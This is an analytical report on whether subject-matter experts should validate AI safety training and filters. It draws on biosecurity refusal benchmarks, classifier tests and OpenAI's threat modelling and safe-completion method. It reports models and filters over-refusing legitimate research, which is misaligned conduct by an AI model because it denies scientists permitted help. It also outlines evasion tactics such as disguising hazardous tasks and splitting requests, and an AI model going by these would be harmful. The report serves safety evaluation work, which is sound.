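# Using subject-matter experts to validate safety training and mitigations for frontier AI models

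## What the experts are asked to check, and the argument for asking them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The best known are language models, which answer questions, write computer code and carry out longer tasks, and which have absorbed a great deal of published science, medicine and engineering in training. Some of that knowledge is dual-use: it serves legitimate and harmful purposes alike. Research on pathogens is the usual example, and it appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). A model that knows this research can help to develop vaccines, and it might also help someone to make a pathogen more dangerous. (The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined a year later.)

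Developers try to keep a model's benefits while preventing its harms. They use safety training to change how the model responds, and they add filters, monitoring and access rules. All of these measures are called mitigations, or often "safeguards".

An engineer can see that a model refused a question about virology, but has a harder time judging whether it should have. The proposal is therefore to have subject-matter experts, people with training and working experience in the relevant field, check the safety training and mitigations.

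### The measures

The measures are easier to compare using a harmless example. Suppose a developer wants its model to be a good cooking assistant that never reveals one company's secret sauce recipe.

With data filtering, the developer removes documents that contain the recipe before training starts. The Forum points out that removing everything related to the recipe would spoil the model for ordinary cooks, and that the model may still work out the recipe from harmless pieces of information left in the data. With unlearning, the developer trains the finished model further so that it loses the recipe but keeps the rest of its cooking knowledge. A small set of new examples may bring the recipe back.

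Refusal training changes the model's behaviour without removing its knowledge. The model learns to decline "How do I make this sauce?" but still explain how to thicken a gravy. Developers use several methods, often in combination. They write example answers for the model to imitate, have people compare pairs of answers and reward the model for the preferred kind, or have another AI system make the comparisons according to written principles. A variant, safe-completion training, teaches the model to give a general answer instead of a flat refusal, such as explaining why such sauces taste sharp without giving quantities. Taking any of these methods too far causes over-refusal, where the model also declines harmless questions, such as those about tomatoes.

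Classifiers are models that sort text into categories. One might check every question and draft answer and block any that would reveal the recipe. Monitoring looks for patterns across conversations, such as a customer who asks about the vinegar on Monday and the spices on Tuesday. Account enforcement follows when the pattern looks bad. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) lists steps ranging from warnings and rate limits to bans, with a right of appeal. It also cautions that some people trip the filters because they are looking for help with a subject like self-harm.

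Finally, tiered access gives different users different versions of a model. The sauce company's cooks, for example, can have the recipe once they are verified. The Forum's own example is a model with fewer restrictions on pathogen characteristics for verified medical researchers who work on vaccines. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology content into three tiers for such a scheme, with 542 test prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates.

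Some of these measures are better established than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) reports that every member company's published safety framework includes refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. Data filtering and custom-trained classifiers appear in some of the frameworks, and the Forum marked unlearning as experimental.

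All of them depend on somebody using their judgement about cooking to decide which documents contain the recipe, which of two answers reveals too much, and what a suspicious series of questions looks like.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Specialists can help a developer measure what a model can do, test whether a mitigation works, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. People often call all three "expert evaluation", though they are quite different tasks.

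Capability assessments test whether a model could produce harmful instructions if it had no safeguards. Refusals and filters interfere with that test, so the UK government's 2023 document recommends giving outside evaluators a version of the model without them. The assessments are based on threat models, which describe who might cause harm, by what steps, and where a model could help them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers draw up these threat models "usually in consultation with domain experts".

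To measure a mitigation, testers need the complete system with every safeguard switched on, as customers use it. They check whether it withholds dangerous information, even when someone tries hard to extract it, and whether it still helps ordinary users. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, treats safeguard evaluation as a separate subject. Under its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and judges whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

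To judge the remaining risk, the decision-maker needs not only test results but also estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model, how able and persistent they are, how bad the outcome would be, and what society gains from the model in the meantime. The Forum treats testing a mitigation and judging the remaining risk as a single stage, "mitigation assessment", but the step from one to the other is large. According to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the AI security community had no systematic way to turn the results of safeguard tests into risk estimates that could inform a decision. Some developers and outside researchers have started to build models to do this, which the Forum describes as combining data on how hard a safeguard is to get around with experts' estimates of who the adversaries are.

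Expert validation helps measure whether safety training and mitigations work. It starts from capability tests, which show what needs guarding, and supplies part of the evidence for the decision about remaining risk. These tasks are often confused. For example, a virologist's exam questions can usefully measure how much virology a model knows, but they don't test whether the model's classifier blocks the right questions.

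"Validation" also needs a narrower meaning than "testing". It means checking that a safety measure works in practice, as well as that the model follows the policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the standard internal test, in which developers write prompts and check whether the model's answers fit the company's own policy. A model can pass this test even if the policy is bad. Suppose a policy is meant to protect a sauce recipe and tells the assistant to refuse any question that names the sauce. An engineer can confirm that the assistant refuses those questions. A cook would notice that it still gives the full recipe when asked, "What do I get if I reduce these six things for an hour?", because that question doesn't name the sauce.

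### Recall, precision and false positives

Most classifier results are reported as two or three rates. The invented counts below describe 1,000 questions to the cooking assistant and what its classifier did with them.

| | Would give the recipe away | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Classifier lets through | 10 | 900 | 910 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

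Recall is the share of harmful cases that the measure catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked cases that are harmful, here 40 of 90, or 44%. A false positive is a harmless question that the classifier blocks. There are 50, about 5% of all harmless questions.

Raising recall tends to lower precision. A stricter classifier will catch some of the ten questions that slipped through, but it will also block more honest cooks. The problem is worse when harmful questions are rare. If only 50 questions in a million were attempts to get the recipe, the same classifier, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, would block about 50,000 harmless questions to stop 40 harmful ones. The Forum's biology taxonomy lists this problem among the limits of automated monitoring, since filters may block many legitimate scientific queries.

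All of these figures depend on someone's judgment about which 50 questions would give the recipe away. Suppose an experienced cook goes through the 910 questions that the classifier let through and finds 20 more that look like ordinary cooking questions but whose answers contain the one step that matters. The number of harmful questions rises from 50 to 70, and recall falls from 80% to 57%, although the classifier has not changed. A developer whose labels come from people outside the field can therefore report a high recall in good faith and be wrong, and nothing in the table would show the error.

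### What the Frontier Model Forum claimed

The clearest industry statement that mitigations need experts is a single sentence in the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief of 31 July 2024. Under the heading "Draw on domain expertise", the brief advises evaluators to consult subject-matter experts on risks outside their own competence as they design, assess and improve a test. It then extends the advice to safety training and mitigation measures, which "likely require subject matter expertise to maintain a high degree of accuracy and efficacy".

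The Forum offers no evidence for this argument, such as a case in which a measure failed for lack of a specialist or a comparison of measures built with and without one. It also doesn't specify how many experts to involve, who should choose them, what they should review, or what power they should have to send a measure back. It sensibly advises evaluators to bring in a range of views and discuss them openly where science has not settled a risk, but that advice is about designing evaluations. Because the brief draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts from the member companies, it is good evidence of what people inside those companies believed in 2024 but weak evidence that they were right.

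Readers may also take more from the sentence than it states. It concerns expertise in *implementing* the measures, so a company could satisfy it by hiring two biologists to help write training examples. Asking independent specialists to check the finished product goes further and requires a separate argument.

In October 2023, before the Forum's brief, the UK government had already suggested that companies consult biosecurity experts when they audit training data, because information relevant to biological weapons "may not be readily obvious to non-experts". This reason is plausible and goes a step further than the Forum did, but it too was given without data, as part of an example in a list of possible practices.

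Later publications from the Forum do little to fill the gap. *Frontier Mitigations*, which gives the most detail on how the measures work, has domain experts help with threat models, join outside teams that attack the safeguards (red teaming), and estimate what adversaries are like. It does not mention them in its passages on refusal training and classifiers, where somebody has to decide which answers are acceptable. The cyber report of February 2026 comes closer, but it only suggests that security experts "could rate pairs of model responses" to ambiguous questions. None of the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to the end of July 2026, is devoted to the expert validation of mitigations.

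### The argument in four premises

Since the Forum asserted the conclusion and left out the reasoning, anyone who wants to test the claim has to supply it. What follows is a reconstruction, and the Forum has not endorsed it. To get from "experts know the field" to "experts should validate the measures", one needs something like this:

1. Telling harmful from harmless help in a specialist field takes specialist knowledge.
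2. Developers can put that knowledge into rules, training data and automated graders, which are models that score other models' answers.
3. Experts agree with one another well enough to serve as a standard.
4. A measure that matches expert judgement reduces real harm.

The first premise justifies the cost of experts. If careful laypeople with a good rulebook could sort the questions equally well, developers should hire them instead. The premise is clearly false for easy cases, since a layperson can tell that a model should refuse a user who announces a plan to poison people. It has to hold for borderline cases, where the wording is innocent and the danger lies in a technical detail. Even there, people are no longer the only source of specialist knowledge. A model that knows the field could in principle sort the questions, though someone would then have to validate that model.

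Even if only an expert can judge a conversation, no expert can read every one. Expert knowledge therefore has to be built into a system that runs without the expert, and some of it can be lost in the process. The Forum concedes that its members' training on written principles works only as well as the principles are clear and complete, and that a classifier may misapply the rules it was trained on. Expert knowledge is also hard to turn into training data when the best of it is a feel for what looks wrong. Secrecy can add to the problem by limiting what experts may share, as with the classifier for nuclear questions that Anthropic developed with the US government.

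Agreement among experts matters because without it "matches expert judgement" has no fixed meaning. If a second cook had gone through those 910 questions and found five dangerous ones instead of 20, recall would have been 73% instead of 57%, and the developer could not have known which figure to believe. Experts can't be expected to agree perfectly, but they need to agree closely enough that a classifier's measured quality depends more on the classifier than on who labelled the test.

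The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the one a panel is least able to settle by reading answers. A filter might agree with the experts in every case and still prevent nothing, because the same information is a web search away or because another developer offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. The Forum raises the first possibility in the 2024 brief and the second in its biology taxonomy. A patient user might also split a dangerous request into pieces that any expert would approve individually. Even if the premise fails, there is still some reason to consult experts. They could tell a developer which harmless questions its filters block, and the vaccine researcher who gets an answer instead of a refusal is better off whether or not the filter ever stops an attack.

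## Why telling dangerous from harmless requests takes specialist knowledge

A model that answers biology questions can err by helping someone with dangerous work or by refusing someone whose work is harmless. Dangerous help may go unnoticed until harm follows, but a mistaken refusal annoys the user immediately. "My daily experience is one of frustration," Patrick Boyle of American Wetware said in May 2026 about using frontier models for bioengineering. His remark appears in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a post by the biology software company LatchBio.

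A layperson with a word list can't reliably tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, because alarming words also appear in harmless requests and can be left out of dangerous ones. Researchers who develop an antivenom have to write about toxins, and researchers who develop vaccines have to write about how viruses escape the immune system. Someone with harmful plans has every reason to avoid such words and to present the work as crop improvement or everyday laboratory practice. The danger may then lie in a detail of the method, or in an attached file of genetic data that a layperson can't interpret.

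### Hazards hidden in ordinary-looking tasks

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around this problem. Fourteen subject-matter experts wrote 107 tasks for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out work in several steps). Of these, 61 are routine tasks adapted from published research, and 46 are fictional projects that look like real research but conceal a biosecurity hazard. The researchers gave the tasks to 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software through which it uses its tools.

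The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards, so a biologist with an honest project was more likely to be refused than an attacker who disguised a harmful one. The gap widened as the organisms in the tasks required more laboratory containment.

The two refusal rates also rose and fell together across the 16 configurations, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The researchers concluded that the wording of the request triggered both kinds of refusal. The routine tasks were full of expressions such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The hazardous tasks avoided the obvious words but still contained technical terms, such as "DNA assembly", that a filter might associate with risk. A system that reacts to such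 terms will refuse some tasks of both kinds, and making it stricter will increase both refusal rates.

The correlation alone would not prove this, because some developers are stricter than others, and a strict developer's model might refuse more of everything even if it could assess the biology reasonably well. But such a model should still refuse hazardous tasks more often than routine ones, and nearly every configuration refused the routine ones more often. Together, the correlation and this reversal are good evidence that something other than danger drives the refusals. However, the sample is small, and the 16 configurations are not independent observations, because those that use the same provider's models pass through the same filters.

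Those filters produced most of the refusals. In most configurations, the provider's filter blocked a request before the agent started to reason about it. LatchBio reports that with GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. The surface-text explanation therefore applies mainly to the filters.

### Classifiers that react to disease names

The large providers keep their filters private, so outsiders see only that something blocked the request. LatchBio, which had helped build the benchmark, examined one layer separately by running six freely available classifiers on 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones. It published the results as *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*.

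Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 76% of them, but it also refused 22 of the 40 routine tasks. Its precision was about 53%, compared with 45% for flagging tasks at random, since 45% of the tasks were hazardous. Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the hazards. Shieldstral, which Mistral had just released, returns a score instead of a verdict. Its average score was higher for the routine tasks than for the hazardous ones, and no threshold would have made it reliable at telling them apart.

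The classifiers refused some legitimate research because it named pathogens or diseases. Five of the six refused a set of tools for engineering *Salmonella* genomes, a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, and a study of how a meningitis virus binds to cells. Four refused an Ebola diagnostic test. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass harm 34 times to legitimate research and three times to actual hazards. It usually labelled the hazards it caught "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the task included a script or a sequence file. An engineer who looked only at the score would have counted those as successes, and only someone who understood the task could see that the classifier had flagged it for the wrong reason.

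This evidence comes from a company's blog post about a small test that put the classifiers at a disadvantage. Most were built for general safety, and only one has a published category that mentions biological weapons. LatchBio also had to paste long stretches of genetic data into the text, which sent one classifier into a repetitive loop. The results are weak evidence about the providers' private filters or about classifiers designed for specialist fields, such as ExpGuard. They do show how general-purpose classifiers perform on biology when developers use them off the shelf.

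### Where the wrong refusals fall

BioTIER is a three-tier set of 542 prompts that Marshall and colleagues built at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The prompts are direct requests for information, without a hazard hidden inside a project. Experts had to approve each prompt by consensus in three rounds of review. The most dangerous tier has 249 prompts that a model should refuse from everyone, with a narrow exception for people who test the safeguards. The second tier has 149 prompts on dual-use research that a model should refuse from the general public but could answer for verified scientists. The last 144 prompts are harmless, but Marshall and colleagues deliberately placed 60 of them close to the boundary, with questions about virus life cycles, for example, or the history and policy of biological weapons.

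Each of 52 models from ten developers received every prompt ten times. The share of dangerous and dual-use prompts correctly refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%.

The two models' wrong refusals cluster near the boundary. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 33 harmless prompts, 23 of them near the boundary. It refused 38% of the harmless prompts near the boundary and 12% of the rest, compared with 35% and 8% for Opus 4.7. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio describes these as judgement-call errors rather than blanket refusals of biology. That is mostly fair, although both models also refused some questions on ordinary subjects such as protein engineering.

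This pattern supports the first premise more directly than the LatchBio results do. Anyone can see that a classifier is broken if it labels malaria control "Sexual Content". The strictest models in BioTIER get most of the obvious cases right. They go wrong in a narrow set of cases where dangerous and harmless requests use the same vocabulary but differ in how much practical help an answer would give. A developer who wants to fix those errors needs someone who can tell the dangerous requests from the harmless ones.

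BioTIER also found an error that word lists and general caution had missed. On one theme in the most dangerous set, left unnamed for safety, 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts. Even Sonnet 4.6 answered half of them. Perhaps the people who wrote the developers' rules did not realise that the topic was dangerous, which is a failure that expert validation should catch. Or perhaps the developers' own advisers considered the topic and disagreed with SecureBio. The scores don't show which explanation is true, and a developer would need to consult a specialist to find out.

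A BioTIER score measures agreement with a policy that SecureBio's experts wrote, as Beam's developer points out in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam refused 64.6% of the prompts it should have refused under that policy. The consensus rule also favours prompts on which experts agree, so the most contested requests are likely to be missing. Any substantive answer to a dangerous prompt counts as a failure, even if the answer is wrong and would not work. Three small language models judged whether each reply was a refusal, and they agreed in about 96% of cases. That judgement requires no knowledge of biology, unlike working out whether an answer would have helped an attacker, which BioTIER leaves for later versions.

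The results also went out of date quickly. On 2 July 2026 the authors retested four models they had first tested five to seven weeks earlier.

| Model | Correct refusals, May 2026 | Correct refusals, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The prompts, grading and model names had not changed. For Gemini, Google's outer filter went from producing none of the refusals to producing nearly all of them, which suggests that Google had added a filter in the meantime. If an expert had approved GPT-5.5's behaviour in May, that approval would have been out of date by July because the behaviour users got had changed.

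Gemini's improvement had little effect on how it handled harmless prompts. All four models' scores on those prompts moved by no more than about two percentage points, so a developer can catch more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones, at least on these prompts. This seems to conflict with the 0.91 correlation in BioSecBench-Refusal, probably partly because BioTIER's harmless prompts are shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, while the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are real research with data attached. A filter that allows textbook questions can still obstruct scientists' work.

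### An official list in place of an expert

Before hiring specialists, a developer might try the cheaper option of having laypeople look up names in government lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used such lists in place of expert judgement to label its prompts, so it gives a good idea of how well they can substitute for specialists.

Their benchmark has 141 requests for help with computational protein design, in 47 groups of three. The requests in each group share a task but differ in target. One request might be for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, the next for one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the last for one that binds to a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of controlled agents. They label these benign, borderline and dual-use, respectively. They put each request to each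 of 19 models five times.

On identical prompts, refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that the authors included for comparison, to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The overall rate is a poor measure of quality, though, since a model can reach a high one by refusing everything. The authors therefore subtract the refusal rate on benign requests from the rate on dual-use requests. (Expressed as a fraction, this difference is a standard statistic called Youden's J.)

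| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign requests more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use requests were already at their maximum. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts but refused 58% of the benign requests in this test. Whether a model looks over-cautious depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose, and choosing a realistic set requires someone who knows what scientists ask for.

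Grok 4.20 has the best score in the table, but models score higher for reacting to the name of the target. A protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin could be the starting point for an antidote, yet the list-based labels count refusing to help design it as a success. The list shows which organisms and toxins are dangerous but not which kinds of help with them are dangerous, so a layperson working from it would make the same mistake.

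Much of the variation in refusal rates between models has nothing to do with expertise. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose, which any sensible system should refuse. Seven models refused every time. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only once in 75 attempts, a failure their developers can recognize without a virologist's help.

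RefusalBench also suggests that refusals don't depend on surface wording alone. Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme when the target was a harmless human protein. A filter that looked only for the names of dangerous organisms would have let both kinds of request through. Anthropic's system seems to respond to how directly someone could use the result, which is a better basis for refusal, though an 84% refusal rate is far too high for harmless proteins. RefusalBench did not test reworded prompts and acknowledges that keywords might still explain the difference.

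### If models know more than virologists

This evidence shows that current systems make mistakes a specialist would catch, but it doesn't show that the specialist has to be human. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros et al., 2025) covers practical laboratory problems that people usually learn to solve at the bench. Expert virologists answered only about 22% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's o3, a model from the same year, did better than 94% of them within their own specialities. SecureBio reports on its public dashboard that frontier models have overtaken its human-expert baselines and are still improving. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of longer biological tasks, every model beat the median human participant. These results raise the question of why developers should pay specialists to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones if a better-informed model could do it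 in seconds.

These tests measure knowledge of a field, while validation requires judging which help matters to an attacker. A question about why a laboratory procedure failed has a correct answer, but whether a model should give that answer to a stranger depends on what the stranger probably knows already, where such people tend to get stuck, what they could find in a library, and how many honest researchers need the same advice. A model could score 100% on the virology test without making any of these judgements. OpenAI's biological content taxonomy is one attempt to write them down.

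The distinction is sound, but it only shows that the tests don't settle the question. A model that knows the field might also have good judgement about attackers. Wintermute and colleagues came close to testing this by asking agents to decide whether each task should be accepted or refused on biosecurity grounds, rather than to do it. LatchBio reports that GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the 46 hazardous tasks, up from 13%, a gain of about three tasks at most. GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose from 4% to 20%. The provider's filter still blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model, so GPT-5.5 refused about a third of the routine tasks it received.

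Wintermute and colleagues see promise in giving models room to reason about risk, but they call these estimates preliminary because the filters left them so few real decisions to study. So far, asking GPT-5.5 for a risk assessment has made it more likely to treat requests as dangerous, but not much better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

One of the classifiers in LatchBio's test, gpt-oss-safeguard, failed in a similar way. Its reasoning, which users can read, mentioned the right concept, dual-use research, in at least 68% of trials, but it still concluded that the hazardous tasks were harmless in 84% of trials. In one case it classified a disguised project as ordinary crop improvement without analyzing the genetic construct that made it dangerous. However, this was a small model working without tools, and a stronger one might well do that analysis.

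Some results already favour the objection. *ABC-Bench* worded one task to hide its harmful purpose, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, so they were evidently responding to more than alarming words. The two Claude models also refused more than half of the attempts at another task, so some of these refusals may reflect general caution. A harmless version of the disguised task would settle this, but the published refusal rates do not include one. More recently, LatchBio retested an updated version of Grok 4.6 and rated it the best model so far on its combined score for refusing disguised hazards and completing routine research. Either half could have raised that score, but if both improved, the link between refusing disguised hazards and refusing routine research holds only for some models.

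If the reply is right that knowing virology is not the same as knowing what helps an attacker, then a virologist is not automatically qualified to validate a safeguard either. Most virologists have never had to think about how an amateur with bad intentions would fail. SecureBio's prompt writers included specialists in virology, microbiology and biosecurity, and on this argument the biosecurity specialists are harder to replace than the others.

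A direct test of the first premise would give the same borderline requests to biosecurity specialists, careful laypeople with a good rulebook, and a strong model with time to investigate, then compare their verdicts with a separate assessment of how much each answer would add to an attack. The three benchmarks instead check models against labels from experts or official lists. They are good evidence that word lists, lists of organisms and off-the-shelf classifiers are poor substitutes for a specialist, but much weaker evidence that a frontier model will remain a poor substitute.

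## Turning expert threat models into rules for training

The argument's second premise is that developers can write down a specialist's judgement in a form that training can use. This work starts when the developer decides which attacks it is worried about, before anyone writes a training example.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes that stage for a model that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes alongside a model.) OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of capability as a precaution, so it had to decide what they should block.

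### From attackers to critical steps

OpenAI built its threat model with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, and a wider group of reviewers, some of them from SecureBio, helped refine it. Together they asked what harm a capable model might lead to, in what scenarios, and what routes an attacker would take. For each route, they asked which steps the attacker must get past, how a model could help, which weaknesses in OpenAI's systems the attacker would exploit, and what OpenAI could do about them.

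They described several types of attacker with different motives, resources and skills. They focused on scenarios that were plausible with current science, in which AI played a central part and the result was serious harm. Then they mapped, stage by stage, how someone might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus, listing dozens of techniques, and outside experts checked the map.

OpenAI calls a step critical if an attacker who fails at it must give up or lose a lot of time, several types of attacker commonly go through it, and AI would be of central help with it. In the cooking example, someone who wants to copy the secret sauce needs a saucepan, but buying one isn't critical because the assistant doesn't help with that. Working out the proportions of the spices is critical because every copyist has to do it and the assistant could do most of the work. OpenAI would call designing a convincing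 label semi-critical, because copyists commonly use one and the assistant could easily design it, but a person can copy the sauce without it.

OpenAI also estimated from the map that an attacker would have to keep consulting the model for weeks or months. It therefore focused more on preventing universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on question after question, than on preventing every bad answer. Those priorities are wrong if an attacker needs only a few answers.

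### The pathway the experts added

OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability covers models that might help novices make and use known biological threats. During the threat modelling, the experts identified another pathway, in which a model directly helps skilled people create, modify and use such threats. OpenAI reports that it also mitigated this pathway before the release.

OpenAI already knew about the danger of misuse by highly skilled people, which *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had mentioned a month earlier. But it designed its default for dual-use questions around novices. The model should offer general insights that an expert can use and withhold the detail that a novice would need.

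That default protects poorly against skilled attackers. A novice can't do much with a general answer, but a trained biologist can fill in the details and may get most of the benefit from a hint about which approach to try. OpenAI reports that seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience.

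OpenAI doesn't explain which safeguards it added or changed for the skilled attacker, and it recruited only non-specialists to test how much the finished system would help someone. The experts changed what the company set out to guard against, but its public account doesn't show whether they also changed the rules the model learned.

### Three levels of content and two trained behaviours

OpenAI used the threat model to write a content taxonomy, a graded list of what the model may provide. The table gives its three main levels, each with an invented question about the secret sauce.

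| Level | What it covers in biology | Cooking equivalent | Response to the public | Response to vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use | "Help me convince the company's spice supplier that I work there." | Refusal | Refusal |
| High-risk dual-use | Help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating agent | "My copy of the sauce comes out thin. What temperature, and for how long?" | General answer without actionable detail | Detailed answer |
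| Low-risk dual-use | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | "Why do sauces thicken as they simmer?" | Answer | Answer |

OpenAI used this list to train the model to refuse every request for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The column for vetted users describes a trusted-access programme that OpenAI was still building in July 2025 for fields such as biodefence.

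A layperson could probably classify the question about the supplier. The question about the thin sauce is harder because an honest cook with a recipe of her own would ask it in the same words. If the right temperature is in every cookbook, telling a stranger gives nothing away. But if this sauce separates above a certain temperature, and every copyist fails at that point, that temperature is most of the secret. Somebody who has made the sauce would know which is the case. The phrase "meaningfully uplifting" in OpenAI's definition describes what to estimate, but a reader without experience in the field can't make the estimate from the definition alone.

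OpenAI acknowledges that its policy may conflict with expert assessments, because experts have not reached full consensus on dual-use technologies, and that some high-risk content may get through as a result. It considered this risk acceptable because its policy leaned towards refusing too much. Refusing too much can block legitimate research, since OpenAI says the policy's middle level includes work on vaccines and medicines.

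### Rewarding an answer that is both safe and useful

A model has to learn where a general answer should stop. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models were trained to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with o3, which was trained that way. Given two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance, o3 answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

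A choice between refusing and answering works badly for dual-use questions, because the user's intent often can't be inferred from the wording and the danger depends on how detailed the answer is. Telling a model to refuse all virology questions fails students and researchers, but telling it to answer them all gives dangerous details to anyone who asks.

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, Yuan and colleagues give a model a prompt together with the written policy for that kind of content, and record its reasoning and answer. They remove the unsafe answers and train on the rest without showing the policy, so the model learns to apply the policy from memory. The examples contain three types of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

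The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Two other models score each answer between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by clearly explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. Invented scores for the thin sauce question illustrate this.

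| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains in general why sauces stay thin | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Adds the exact temperature | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Gives the whole recipe | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The general explanation gets the higher reward, as intended. Now suppose that whoever wrote the policy didn't know that the temperature matters, and the answer containing it gets 0.8 for safety instead of 0.5. Its reward rises to 0.72, and training pushes the model towards revealing the temperature. Because the two scores are multiplied, extra detail increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. The method therefore needs someone to judge how much each detail would help an attacker, and if that judgment is wrong, training teaches the model the mistake.

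Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI changed the limit for requests connected with wrongdoing to "meaningful facilitation", which means an answer that would materially lower the barrier to harm, for example through instructions, troubleshooting, ideas or sensitive data. The model may broadly describe well-known methods of car theft, but may not give targeted help with a theft. Most adults can apply this test to car theft, but applying it to virology requires knowing what usually stops an attacker, which the critical steps in the threat model are meant to record.

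### What the safe-completion experiments measured

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the answers. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts. Among safe answers to openly malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale because the model now offered warnings and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones.

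They also ran 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. On these prompts, the controlled comparison showed no gain in safety, but helpfulness rose by about half a point. GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3, and its unsafe answers were less severe. The grader rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

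The model that graded safety used OpenAI's policy, so a high score means that an answer complied with that policy. To get an outside view, Yuan and colleagues had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing the policy. In the controlled comparison, these reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

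However, OpenAI had recruited the reviewers for their record on knowledge work, and Yuan and colleagues don't mention whether they had any training in biology or security. Such reviewers can tell whether an answer looks useful and responsible, but they may not notice that a general-looking paragraph contains a critical temperature. The experiments are good evidence that the training moves a model towards the line in the policy, but they provide little evidence about whether that line is in the right place for biology.

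### Written principles as a way to carry expertise

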